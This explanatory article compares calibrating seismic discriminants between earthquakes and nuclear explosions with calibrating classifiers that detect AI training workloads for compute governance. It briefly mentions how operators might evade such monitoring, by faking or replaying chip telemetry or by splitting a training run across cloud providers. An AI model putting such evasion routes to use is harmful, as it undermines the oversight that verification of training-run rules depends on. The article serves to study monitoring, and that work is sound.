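# Ground-truth calibration data for seismic discrimination and for AI workload classifiers

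## What ground truth and calibration mean for earthquakes and for computing

Seismic discrimination means telling earthquakes from underground explosions by the ground motion they produce. Organised work on it began in the 1950s, when governments wanted to detect each other's nuclear tests. AI workload classification is a similar but much newer field. A workload is the computing job a processor is running, and a workload classifier is a program that infers the kind of job from measurements such as power draw, without reading the code or the data. The kind that matters most for AI policy is training, the process that produces a model.

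Seismic monitoring and AI workload monitoring both need a rule for identifying the source of a signal when nobody can observe that source directly. Physics suggests roughly what the rule should look like, but setting the exact threshold and measuring the error rate on either side of it requires past events whose sources are known from other evidence. Seismologists have collected such events for decades, often region by region. Monitoring AI chips would require an equivalent collection for computing, and that work is at an early stage.

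### Waves from earthquakes and explosions

A seismic source sends body waves through the interior of the Earth and surface waves along the top of it. Body waves are either P waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first, or S waves, which shear it sideways and move at about 60 per cent of the speed of P waves. Explosions are efficient at making P waves, while typical earthquakes are efficient at making S waves and surface waves, according to the US National Research Council's report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

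Earthquakes and explosions produce different waves because their sources differ in shape, size and speed. An explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock in all directions at once, and a perfectly even push would create no shear. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, and that motion is shear from the start. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) points out that a fault rupture also covers a large area compared with the cavity an explosion leaves, and releases its energy over a longer time. A large, slow source puts more of its energy into long-wavelength, low-frequency waves, the range in which surface waves are strongest.

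The same report compares a nuclear test named Kearsarge with an earthquake at Yucca Mountain, both in Nevada and both recorded in Pasadena, California. Their local magnitudes, which depend on fairly rapid shaking, were almost equal, at 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times larger.

### The Ms:mb comparison and the P/S ratio

A discriminant is a measured quantity whose value tends to differ between two kinds of event. The classic one for large, distant events compares two magnitudes. Seismologists compute the body-wave magnitude, mb, from the first few seconds of the P wave:

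mb = log10(A/T) + B + C

Here A is the amplitude of the P wave, T its period, B a correction for the event's distance and depth, and C a correction for the station's systematic bias. Seismologists then average the results over stations. They calculate the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, in a similar way from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a factor of ten in amplitude. For a given mb, an explosion usually has a lower Ms than a shallow earthquake, and the Ms:mb comparison uses this difference to distinguish the two.

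*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) lists the magnitudes that the International Data Centre, the analysis office of the test-ban treaty organisation, assigned to North Korea's six nuclear tests. The largest, in September 2017, had an mb of 6.07 and an Ms of 4.91. The smallest, in 2006, had an mb of 4.08 and no Ms. The missing Ms fits a general limit. The 20-second surface waves from small events are hard to detect, so conventional Ms can't be measured below about mb 4.0 to 4.5.

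Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, noted that the three North Korean tests announced by then had higher Ms values than other explosions of similar mb, and that the physical basis of the mb:Ms comparison was still not fully understood. The physics above explains the direction of the difference between earthquakes and explosions, but people learned how large and variable it is from known events.

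For smaller events, seismologists need stations closer to the source, at regional distances of up to roughly 2,000 km (1,600 km in the National Research Council's 2012 report). The waves recorded there travel through the crust and uppermost mantle, the most complicated part of the Earth, and the path strongly affects the signal. The usual discriminant is the P/S ratio, the amplitude of the P waves divided by that of the S waves. It is usually higher for explosions than for earthquakes.

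Walter, Matzel and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Observations of Earthquake-Explosion Discrimination Using P/S Ratios*, compared neighbouring earthquakes and explosions at test sites around the world. They found that the P/S ratio separated the two poorly near 1 Hz (one vibration per second) but well at frequencies above about 3 Hz. These data corrected early models, which had predicted a high ratio for explosions at every frequency. Real explosions do make S waves, mostly at low frequencies. Pyle and Walter (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Emplacement Conditions on Explosion P/S Ratios*, list several mechanisms that might produce them, including the conversion of P waves into S waves, and report no broad agreement on which matters most.

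Analysts normally work with the logarithm of the P/S ratio, after correcting both amplitudes for the size of the event and the path its waves took. Pyle and Walter explain that corrected earthquakes should then scatter around zero, with explosions above it. Suppose the rule is to call anything above 0.20 an explosion, and a station records an event with a corrected P amplitude of 300 units and an S amplitude of 150. The ratio is 2, and log10(2) is about 0.30, so the rule classifies the event as an explosion. Another event has corrected amplitudes of 80 and 100, which give a ratio of 0.8 and a logarithm of about −0.10, so the rule classifies it as an earthquake. The difficulty lies in making the corrections and choosing the threshold.

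### What a chip does when it trains a model

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide each training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it works back from the errors to calculate how each parameter should change. The optimizer update then changes the parameters, and the cycle starts again. Inference, the use of a trained model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass.

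A workload classifier can use physical differences between training a model and running it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so training on a batch of examples takes roughly three times as much calculation as running the model on it. High energy use alone is weak evidence of training, though, because a chip serving many users can use just as much. The optimizer update is more distinctive. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the speed of the chip's memory to limit this phase, so it should draw less power than the others, and their recordings show a brief, deep dip in power during it.

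An observer who cannot read the program can still measure several things. The easiest to collect is telemetry, the readings a processor reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of them, taken once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. But software under the operator's control reads these values, so a dishonest operator might fake them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU and sampled the current ten million times a second. An inspector could own such a probe, but would need physical access to the machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) assumes that both the GPU and its host computer may be untrustworthy, and looks for signs of use in processing times and memory delays.

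Cloud companies can also observe whole clusters of machines. They already hold billing records and data on power consumption and the volume of network traffic between machines (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*).

### Why anyone wants a workload classifier

Training the most capable models takes an enormous amount of computation, and several proposals would use that fact to regulate them. Rahman and Tajdari trace these proposals back to Yonadav Shavit, who in 2023 proposed monitoring chips to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. That October, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to the federal government. The order was rescinded in January 2025.

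In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification for agreements between states, including monitoring built into the chips. The same year, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement that would monitor training above certain thresholds and restrict or prohibit it, but would not apply to inference.

The same GPUs can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon, so a count of chips reveals little about how they were used. Heim and colleagues note that knowing what hardware a customer rented, and for how long, can establish whether a large training run was possible but not whether one happened. A rule with a threshold therefore requires both an estimate of how much computing took place and a classifier to judge what kind it was.

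A developer might also split one training run across several cloud companies so that no single part crosses the threshold. Catching this depends on each company recognising its own share as training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both workload classification and workload verification as unsolved problems.

### Ground truth

Ground truth is knowledge of what an event was, obtained independently of the signal being classified. Grant, Coyne and Ryall (1993), who compiled an early ground-truth database for seismologists, required some confirmation of the event type beyond the seismic record, usually from a document or a person. Grant and Carabajal explain in *Ground-Truth Database for Regional Seismic Identification Research* that without such confirmation, researchers have to assume the characteristics of the events they are studying.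 If an analyst labels an event "explosion" because its P/S ratio is high, and then uses it to show that explosions have high P/S ratios, the reasoning is circular.

(Seismologists often use the term for something else. For Gallacher, Garth and colleagues (2025), in *Revising the Seismic Ground Truth Reference Event Identification Criteria*, a ground-truth event is one with a precisely known location, for instance to within 5 km. Such an event helps to map how waves travel, but its status says nothing about a disputed source type.)

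Some labels rest on stronger evidence than others. A firing record from the crew that set off a charge is strong evidence. A Livermore conference paper, *Seismic discrimination between earthquakes and explosions*, had no such records for a station in Morocco and inferred its "known" mine blasts from their clustering in one place and during working hours. This method is sensible, and better than using the P/S ratio itself, but it provides weaker evidence than a firing record. Even official catalogues contain errors. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a list of 76 supposed earthquakes near California's Salton Sea that included six borehole shots.

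In computing, the strongest label comes from running the job yourself, as Rahman and Tajdari did. A cloud customer's own declaration is weaker, and nearly useless if the customer has a reason to lie. Labels also depend on how categories are defined, which is mostly not a problem for earthquakes. Heim and colleagues treat fine-tuning, the further adjustment of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, as separate from training, while Rahman and Tajdari count it as training, as do Gargiulo and Kulp. A label can therefore be accurate under a study's definition but not match the treaty's.

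### Calibration and its errors

Calibration means using events of known type to set a discriminant's corrections, threshold and error rates. Each of these requires different things of the labels.

The first step is to fit the rule. For the P/S ratio, this includes working out how much each type of wave weakens on its way to each station, because path effects can make an earthquake look like an explosion and vice versa. Walter and colleagues fit these corrections using only earthquakes, so the same can be done in regions that have never had a nuclear test. For a workload classifier, fitting means training a program on labelled recordings to find the patterns that distinguish one kind of workload from another.

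Setting the threshold is partly a policy decision. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the rule flags, such as earthquakes called explosions or inference called training. The miss rate is the share of events of interest that it fails to flag, such as nuclear tests called earthquakes or training called inference. Suppose the invented station from earlier has recorded ten known earthquakes, with log10(P/S) values of −0.25, −0.18, −0.10, −0.06, −0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.12, 0.19 and 0.28, and five known explosions, with values of 0.16, 0.26, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.60.

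| Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.20 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 5 |

Any threshold will misclassify some events or workloads, so someone has to decide which kind of error is worse. The International Data Centre leans towards avoiding missed explosions. *mb Variations* (2021), a conference poster, explains that the Centre's screening starts from the hypothesis that an event is an underground explosion and removes the event from consideration only on evidence against that. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier outputs the probability that a workload is training. They suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would set a low threshold, while a cloud company would set a higher one to avoid accusing honest customers. Changing the threshold doesn't require refitting the classifier.

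International bulletins list more than 600 earthquakes a day, so a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would produce over 60 false alarms daily. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high for classifying computing workloads, because of the consequences when a company reports a customer to a regulator.

Measuring a rule's errors is the most demanding use of labels, because it requires events that played no part in the other two uses. The table above makes the rule look better than it is, because anyone choosing a threshold from those fifteen events will pick one that fits them, and it may fail on a sixteenth. Researchers therefore run a held-out test, keeping some labelled data out of the calibration and scoring the rule on that data. The result depends heavily on which data they hold out. Kong and colleagues first divided their recordings at random, and a neural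 network using the raw waveforms scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they held out whole regions instead, its performance fell markedly. The plain P/S ratio scored only 0.87 on the random split but lost much less in a new region. Gargiulo and Kulp held out whole AI models, so that their classifier could not succeed by recognising a model from its training data.

The drop that Kong and colleagues found is an effect of distribution shift, in which new events differ from those used for calibration. Different rock is enough to cause it in seismology, as is a different chip in computing. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers, fitted on a single consumer GPU, were right less than half the time on data-centre chips. A discriminant's transportability is how well it works in a setting other than the one it was calibrated in, and a held-out test measures this only for the kind of change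 the test includes. Gargiulo and Kulp made all their recordings on one H200, so holding out AI models tests transportability to new models but not to the next generation of chips.

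## Catalogues of known explosions and earthquakes

Seismologists can hold out a region to test a discriminant only if they know whether some of its past events were explosions or earthquakes. The main collection for nuclear explosions is the Waveforms From Nuclear Explosions repository, which the American company Leidos maintains with US Department of Defense funding. In their 2019 poster *Waveforms From Nuclear Explosions (WFNE)*, Oancea, Piraino and Kung count 2,157 explosions between 1945 and 2017 and group them into 18 regions by geography and geology. Most of these events lack something that a discriminant needs.

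| What the archive has | Explosions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| An entry of any kind | 2,157 | 100% |
| A location good to 10 km or better | 1,548 | 72% |
| An mb | 925 | 43% |
| Waveforms, in 2019 | 678 | 31% |
| Waveforms, in 2025 | 1,109 | 51% |
| An Ms | 230 | 11% |

The Ms:mb comparison needs both magnitudes, so at most 230 of these explosions can help to calibrate it. Small explosions seldom have an Ms, so these 230 tend to be large, and a threshold fitted to them rests on little data from explosions of the size a cheating government would choose. Also, 526 of the 2,157 explosions took place in the air or under water, which makes them poor examples of underground tests.

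Measuring the P/S ratio requires recordings from stations at regional distance, but the archive's waveform count includes recordings from any distance. For example, one of the oldest explosions with waveforms, an American test of September 1963, has data from an array in Scotland.

The 2025 waveform count comes from *Enhancing the Nuclear Explosions Waveform Repository*, by Oancea, Kung and colleagues. Almost all of the increase since 2019 came from old recordings that Leidos added from other institutions, not from new explosions. Blacknest, a British collection, supplied 60,740 of the 70,013 waveforms added.

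Some American seismic records were nearly lost. *Recovery and Calibration of Legacy Underground Nuclear Test Seismic Data* describes magnetic tapes that hold the only full record of many underground tests. The recovery team plays each tape as audio, separates the signals, and works out each instrument's response from a small weight-lifting test that operators ran before the explosion. The team has digitised tapes from 592 tests. Young reported in 2025 that each event takes more than 1,000 processing steps. For decades, researchers had no usable signals to match with the good records that governments had kept of what these explosions were.

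### How events got their labels

The evidence for most nuclear explosions is confirmation by the government that carried them out. Yang, North and colleagues reviewed an earlier version of the archive country by country in *Worldwide Nuclear Explosions*. Official lists confirmed all 1,032 American explosions and all 715 Soviet ones. France had listed 175 of its 198. China had confirmed its 32 tests up to 1984, and the paper classes 13 later ones as "probable" because seismic stations detected them at the Chinese test site.

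Those 13 labels are weaker than the others because each still depends on seismic records, so they are not fully independent ground truth. The location is good evidence, though, since earthquakes seldom happen exactly where a country tests weapons.

Official lists also lacked many of the coordinates seismologists wanted. Until December 2000 the American list gave coordinates for only six tests, and the Soviet list gave none. Researchers filled the gaps from other sources. A Soviet paper gave positions, accurate to about 100 metres, for 96 underground tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. For the Indian and Pakistani tests, they used satellite images to locate most to within a kilometre and took the location of one test on 13 May 1998 from news reports.

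Yang and colleagues warned that they could not guarantee that their list was complete or that every event on it was nuclear. They counted 2,041 explosions up to 1998, one of them disputed. The later total of 2,157 is 116 higher. North Korea's tests account for only six of those, so most of the increase must come from counting earlier explosions differently.

American tests have the fullest documentation. *Seismic Source Summary for All U.S. Below-Surface Nuclear Explosions* (Springer, Pawloski and colleagues) gives the time, location, yield, burial depth and details of the surrounding rock. This information can explain why a particular explosion produced an odd signal, though it doesn't change the label.

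Information about mine blasts has to come from the mines. Dahle (1989), in *Establishment of a mining explosion data base*, describes a survey that asked mines within range of two Norwegian seismic arrays, NORESS and ARCESS, about their charge sizes and firing practices. Most of the events that the arrays detected each day came from mining. Harris, Ringdal and colleagues (2021), in *Ground Truth Collections for Explosions in Northern Fennoscandia and Russia*, report similar work on Russia's Kola Peninsula. They obtained information on 1,118 explosions and assembled waveforms for about 700.

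Some mines don't keep records. In *A Review of Broadband Regional Discrimination Studies of NTS Explosions*, Taylor (1995) followed up a magnitude 3.5 event in Utah in May 1981 that the catalogue listed as an earthquake but the discriminants kept classifying as an explosion. The engineers at a nearby coal mine had no written record, but they vividly remembered a major collapse that day. The event was neither an ordinary earthquake nor an explosion, and it would probably have stayed unresolved if the engineers hadn't remembered the collapse.

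Earthquakes have no firing record, so seismologists rely on depth, mechanism (the direction in which the fault slipped) and aftershocks to identify them. In June 1992, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck Little Skull Mountain, on the Nevada Test Site. A survey found aftershocks 6 to 12 km down, much deeper than anyone has buried a nuclear device. Depth and mechanism are also seismic evidence, so they are less independent of the P/S ratio than a firing record would be. They are still a reasonable check on it, because depth comes mostly from the arrival times of waves and the ratio comes from their amplitudes.

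Catalogues sometimes label small events as earthquakes by default. Czecze and Bondár (2025), in *Review of Local and Regional Seismicity in the Carpathian Basin*, re-examined Hungary's national bulletin and found that many events first classified as earthquakes were man-made. Such errors lower a good discriminant's measured accuracy, because blasts it identifies correctly are counted as mistakes.

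### What the ground-truth grades measure

Many catalogues give each event a ground-truth grade, written as GT followed by a distance in kilometres. The International Seismological Centre's *IASPEI Ground Truth (GT) reference events (Suspended)* lists 12,278 earthquakes and explosions from 1959 to 2020. In this list, GT5 means that the epicentre (the point on the surface above the source) lies within 5 km of the stated position, with 95 per cent confidence. GT0 means that the position is effectively exact, and GT10 allows an error of 10 km.

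The grades were developed to help locate events more accurately. *Recommendations for Seismic Event Location Calibration Development* (Ringdal, 1999) reports on a workshop in Oslo where forty experts discussed how to improve locations for the test-ban treaty. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors need each event located to within that area. At the time, the database used GT0, GT2, GT10 and GT25, and the experts recommended adding GT5. They also concluded that some parts of the world would probably never have enough known events to reach the 1,000 square kilometre target.

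Gallacher and colleagues' rules for accepting a GT5 earthquake include a station within 10 km, limits on how unevenly the stations surround the event, and a small calculated error. None of them requires evidence that the event was an earthquake. At the finer grades, GT1 and GT2, the International Seismological Centre's list includes both deliberate explosions and rock bursts, which are sudden failures of rock in a mine.

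So the 1,548 in the table above is a count of well-located events. Some events firmly identified as explosions are poorly located. For example, Russia has officially confirmed all the Soviet Union's civil nuclear explosions, but the published positions of some are accurate only to 10–25 km. Location can help identify an event indirectly, by placing it inside a mine or at a test site. The corrections to the P/S ratio also depend on location, because it determines the path the waves took.

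The rules affect which regions have reference events. Gallacher and colleagues describe a New Zealand earthquake that qualified as GT5 with 32 nearby stations. It would have failed if another 114 nearby stations had reported it, because the stations would then have been spaced less evenly around it. They propose a different measure of coverage that would admit more events from more places. The International Seismological Centre stopped adding events while the criteria were under revision, and now publishes the old list as *Legacy Ground Truth (GT) reference events*.

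### Studies of known events, 1971 to 1995

Israelson (1972), in *Seismic Identification Using Short Period Hagfors Data*, compared 177 earthquakes with 32 presumed nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, using recordings from the Hagfors observatory in Sweden. The explosions were only presumed because Russia did not publish its list until 1996, but their timing was good circumstantial evidence, since earthquakes don't cluster at particular seconds of the minute. According to Israelson's table, 25 of the 32 began in the last four seconds of a minute, as they might if they were fired on a schedule and the calculated times were slightly early.

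Seventeen of the explosions came from eastern Kazakhstan, ten from the Urals, three from near the Caspian Sea, one from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya and one from Xinjiang in China. Israelson plotted how long the P-wave signal continued after its first few seconds against how much of its energy was at high frequency. Either measure alone left a lot of overlap between explosions and earthquakes at low magnitudes. Using both separated the Kazakh explosions almost completely from shallow earthquakes, but worked less well in the Urals and near the Caspian. Explosions from the three main areas fell in different parts of the plot, so they did not share a single signature.

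With more detailed measurements of the same signals, Israelson's classifier correctly identified around 90 per cent of the explosions and raised false alarms on a few per cent of the earthquakes. Many of the false alarms were deep earthquakes. In the held-out test, it detected a smaller share of the explosions. Israelson cautioned against reading much into this because the test contained only a few explosions. The small sample does make this detection rate the study's least reliable figure, although it is also the most relevant one for judging new events.

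Unlike Hagfors, the western United States had confirmed explosions and well-studied earthquakes in the same region. Taylor reviews a 1989 study of 233 explosions at the Nevada Test Site and 130 earthquakes, which used four stations 200 to 400 km from the site. Because of weak signals and equipment problems, none of the 363 events had a complete set of reliable measurements. Single discriminants averaged over the network misclassified from a few per cent to 25 per cent of events. Combining discriminants and stations reduced errors to 0–2 per cent of explosions and 3–4 per cent of earthquakes.

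These results are very good, but all the explosions came from one site and the earthquakes from a much wider area. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise the seismic path from Nevada to the four stations. Taylor thought performance might have been worse if the explosions had been more scattered.

A 1994 study by Walter and colleagues reduced this problem by using earthquakes at the test site. It used 130 nuclear explosions, one large chemical explosion and 50 earthquakes, most of them from two sequences at the site. The best combination of discriminants missed no explosions and misclassified two earthquakes, both unusually shallow. Taylor gives the false-alarm rate as 6 per cent. Two errors would be 6 per cent of about 33 earthquakes, so roughly a third of the 50 probably lacked some of the measurements.

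Taylor also examined why a few explosions in the earlier work resembled earthquakes on a discriminant that compares low and high frequencies. Two were deeper than safety required. A third, Queso, was at a fairly normal depth but had a large funnel of loose sand directly above it, which seems to have altered the signal. A country trying to hide a test could choose its depth and perhaps its surroundings, so these few failures are more informative about evasion than the hundreds of explosions that the rule classified correctly. Taylor could explain the failures only because the Nevada records were so detailed.

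Test-ban monitors must also handle much smaller events. The Center for Seismic Studies (1992), a research centre in Virginia, described a new Ground-Truth Database of earthquakes, mine blasts and mine tremors with magnitudes between 2 and 4. *CSS Ground-Truth Database*, by Grant, Coyne and Ryall, reports that the first version had 82 events: 11 earthquakes and 15 quarry blasts from the Vogtland area on the German–Czech border, 25 earthquakes from a swarm near Steigen in Norway, and 31 mine tremors from the Lubin copper basin in Poland.

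ENSCO's *Regional Characterization of Mine Blasts, Earthquakes, Mine Tremors, and Nuclear Explosions* (1993) tested discrimination rules on about 107 events, including some from a second Polish mining district, Upper Silesia. The rules came from earlier work in southern Norway. Under one rule, a P/S ratio below 0.5 counted as strong evidence of an earthquake and a ratio above 2 as a sign of a possible explosion. A program combined this rule with other discriminants by weighted vote.

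In Vogtland, the P/S ratio clearly separated blasts from earthquakes above 8 Hz. The full program identified every Vogtland earthquake correctly and never classified a blast as an earthquake, although it left many blasts unidentified. In the Steigen swarm, it left one of 24 events unidentified and produced no false alarms. These results are evidence that the rules, which came from elsewhere, can transfer to new regions, but they cover only a few dozen events.

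The Polish tremors were harder to classify. Their P/S ratios were roughly in the same range as those of the Vogtland earthquakes, which makes sense if a tremor is mostly rock slipping or breaking. But the full program classified only about 16 of the Lubin events as earthquakes. It classified six as explosions and left seven unidentified. In Upper Silesia, it mostly classified events as explosions or left them unidentified. ENSCO could not say whether these results were mistakes. It believed that most of the events were tremors, but some might have been blasts, or tremors triggered by a blast. Nobody can calculate an error rate from labels this uncertain, because when the program's result and the label disagree, either could be wrong.

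### Mine blasts in place of nuclear tests

The first version of the Ground-Truth Database contains no nuclear explosions, which is normal for regional catalogues. Walter, Harris and Myers (1997) used mining and industrial blasts in *Seismic Discrimination Between Earthquakes and Explosions in the Middle East* because most of the world has no regional recordings of underground nuclear tests.

Three months of recordings at their Moroccan station contained 195 clear regional events. Walter, Harris and Myers sorted these by location, waveform and time of day, and ended up with only 43 presumed blasts and 16 presumed earthquakes. They labelled ten of the 16 as earthquakes because the events happened between 10 pm and 5 am, when they assumed the mines were not blasting. The blasts had a higher P/S ratio on average, but the two groups overlapped substantially even at 6–8 Hz, the highest frequencies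 available. Separating the groups was still difficult in northern Israel, even with better labels. There they had 20 quarry blasts and 30 earthquakes from an existing ground-truth dataset, and the ratio worked reasonably well at two stations and less clearly at two others.

Quarry blasts also differ from underground nuclear tests, which are single explosions at depth. Mines usually fire a row of charges near the surface with short delays between them, a method known as ripple-firing. On the Kola Peninsula, Harris and colleagues compared surface ripple-fired blasts with compact underground blasts of a few tons and only one or two delays, the nearest thing those mines had to a single contained explosion. The P/S ratios of the two types differed significantly, so a threshold that works for the local quarries may be wrong for a nuclear test. Chemical explosions that researchers design themselves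 are a closer match, but there are far fewer of them.

Records of mine blasts are worth collecting because the blasts are common and a monitor has to recognise them. They can show that a station's recordings are good enough to measure a P/S ratio, and that explosions in the area tend to have higher ratios than earthquakes. They are much weaker evidence about the share of nuclear tests that a discrimination rule would miss.

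### Regions with no known explosions

Nuclear explosions are concentrated in very few places. The United States and the Soviet Union account for 1,747 of the 2,041 that Yang and colleagues counted, or 86 per cent. The recordings are also concentrated. *Improvements to a Major Digital Archive of Seismic Waveforms from Nuclear Explosions* covers 3,708 waveforms from Borovoye, a station in Kazakhstan, and 2,575 of them come from explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site. These are valuable for learning how explosions varied at Semipalatinsk, but the waves all crossed much the same rock on their way to the station, so more recordings from there would add very little about Iran or Brazil.

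Size can mislead in the same way as location. Taylor imagines a dataset in which every earthquake has an mb below 4 and every explosion has an mb above 4. A classifier that used only magnitude would separate the two perfectly, but it would mistake any small secret test for an earthquake. Real catalogues are less extreme, but they contain few well-recorded small nuclear explosions.

In a region with no recorded explosions, seismologists can still learn what the local earthquakes look like and flag an event that doesn't fit, which Taylor calls outlier detection. They can measure how often this method would flag a local earthquake by mistake, but they have to use a figure from elsewhere for how often it would miss a local explosion.

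Israelson's data include a single explosion from Xinjiang, about 1,200 km from the Kazakh test site, where the two measures had worked almost perfectly. On the same plot, the Xinjiang explosion fell in the middle of the earthquakes, probably because a second wave arrived about 20 seconds after the first and made the signal look more complicated. This shows that the Kazakh miss rate would have been unsafe to use for Xinjiang, though one event isn't enough to establish a miss rate there.

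Novaya Zemlya had many known nuclear explosions but hardly any earthquakes. On 31 December 1992, a magnitude 2.2 event occurred near the Russian test site there. ENSCO notes that the event would ideally be compared with known events of each type from the same region, but no such set existed. The event's P/S ratio was clearly lower than those of nuclear tests at the site, slightly higher than those of earthquakes at similar distances elsewhere, and comparable to those of Kola mine blasts. ENSCO concluded that the event was not a nuclear explosion and was more likely an earthquake than a chemical blast.

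Confirmed explosions at the same place supported the first conclusion. The second relied on a resemblance to one earlier event, in August 1986. Seismologists had identified that event as an earthquake from its location, magnitude and Ms:mb comparison, without any confirmation from outside seismology.

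## The statistics of calibration: regional corrections, missing classes and sample size

ENSCO compared the Novaya Zemlya event with earthquakes at similar distances to limit the effect of the path. Correcting amplitudes for event size and path allows comparisons across a much wider range of events. Scientists at the US national laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos developed a standard method for this, magnitude and distance amplitude correction (MDAC).

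### Correcting an amplitude for size and distance

MDAC predicts the amplitude that an ordinary earthquake of the same size, in the same place, would produce at a station. Walter, Rodgers and colleagues, in *Regional Body-Wave Discrimination Research*, multiply together a term for each thing that affects the amplitude. Once analysts remove the instrument's own response and take logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

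log10 A = log10 S(f) + η log10 R − 0.434 πfR/(Qv) + log10 K(f) + residual

Here f is the frequency of the wave and R is the distance it travels. S(f) is the strength of the source at that frequency. The second term is geometric spreading, the weakening of a wave as it spreads out, so η is negative. The third term is attenuation, the energy lost to the rock, which depends on the wave's speed v and on a quality factor Q that is high where the rock absorbs little. K(f) is the effect of the ground under the station. The residual is what remains after the other terms are accounted for.

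The source term follows a simple model of an earthquake's spectrum:

S(f) = S0 / (1 + (f/fc)²)

S0 increases with the seismic moment, a measure of the earthquake's size. Above the corner frequency, fc, the signal falls off quickly. In the simplest version, fc is inversely proportional to the cube root of the moment. An earthquake two magnitude units larger has 1,000 times the moment, so its corner frequency is a tenth as high. This shift strongly affects discriminants that compare low and high frequencies. In the Nevada data, a magnitude 3 explosion and a magnitude 5 earthquake have very similar ratios of 1–2 Hz to 6–8 Hz amplitude in Lg, the S waves that travel through the crust.

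The simplest version also assumes that large and small earthquakes release the same stress. Walter and Rodgers's group found that the stress that fitted the 1992 Little Skull Mountain earthquake was too high for two of its aftershocks. *A Revised Magnitude and Distance Amplitude Correction (MDAC2) Procedure* therefore lets the stress vary with size. It also takes the moment from the coda, the long tail of a seismogram. *LLNL's Regional Seismic Discrimination Research* (Walter, Rodgers and colleagues, 1999) reports that coda amplitudes vary four to eight times less between stations than direct-wave amplitudes, so one station's coda can give as precise a magnitude as direct waves at 16 to 64 stations.

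Seismologists fit the remaining terms using only known earthquakes, so the corrected values for earthquakes scatter around zero. Because the model describes an earthquake source, it fits explosions poorly, and the size of the misfit distinguishes them from earthquakes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a station 300 km from an event records it at 7 Hz. From the event's moment, log10 S0 is 5.00 for P waves and 5.85 for S waves, and the corner frequency is 3.5 Hz. The recorded frequency is twice the corner frequency, so the source term is S0/(1 + 2²), or S0/5, which lowers each logarithm by 0.70. Past earthquakes gave an η of −1 and a Q of 600 for both waves. P waves travel at 6.0 km/s and S waves at 3.5 km/s.

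| Term | P wave | S wave |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 4.30 | 5.15 |
| Geometric spreading | −2.48 | −2.48 |
| Attenuation | −0.80 | −1.36 |
| Station effect | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Predicted log amplitude | 1.07 | 1.46 |
| Observed log amplitude | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Residual | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The corrected log10(P/S) is the P residual minus the S residual, 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35. This is above the earlier threshold of 0.20, so the event is classified as an explosion. Without the corrections, the value would be 1.32 − 1.36 = −0.04, and the event would be classified as an earthquake. The 0.39 difference between the two values comes entirely from the correction terms fitted on earthquakes, so poor corrections for a station can cause an event to be misclassified even when the station's recording is perfect.

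### Kriging between known events

The formula treats all paths of the same length alike, but rock varies from path to path. In *Regional Seismic Chemical and Nuclear Explosion Discrimination*, Walter, Taylor and colleagues (2006) measured P/S ratios at a station in Elko, Nevada, and found two California earthquakes that looked abnormal above 10 Hz but not at lower frequencies. They attributed this to the distance correction. Both earthquakes were far from the test site, where most of the other events had occurred.

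Kriging estimates such local differences by predicting the residual at a new place from the residuals of known events, giving the most weight to the nearest ones. In *Regional Seismic Event Characterization Using a Bayesian Kriging Approach*, Fisk, Bottone and McCartor assume that each place has its own average residual, that these averages vary between places with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that individual earthquakes vary around their local average with the same standard deviation. The correlation between the averages at two places falls with distance as exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the separation and α is 6 degrees, or about 670 km.

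Their equations are easy to solve for a few simple cases, such as when every known earthquake happened at a single spot, with an average residual of 0.40.

| Known earthquakes | Distance from them to the new event | Predicted residual | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 km | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0 km | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 670 km | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2,000 km | 0.01 | 0.25 |

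One earthquake moves the prediction only halfway to 0.40, because its residual might be peculiar to that earthquake. Twenty earthquakes move the prediction nearly all the way. Far from any known event, the prediction returns to zero, the worldwide average for that type of region, and the uncertainty to its maximum.

The uncertainty then affects the decision. Fisk and Bottone's rule screens out an event as an earthquake only if its corrected ratio is far below the average for explosions:

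(y − μEX) / √(σ² + 0.22²) < −2.576

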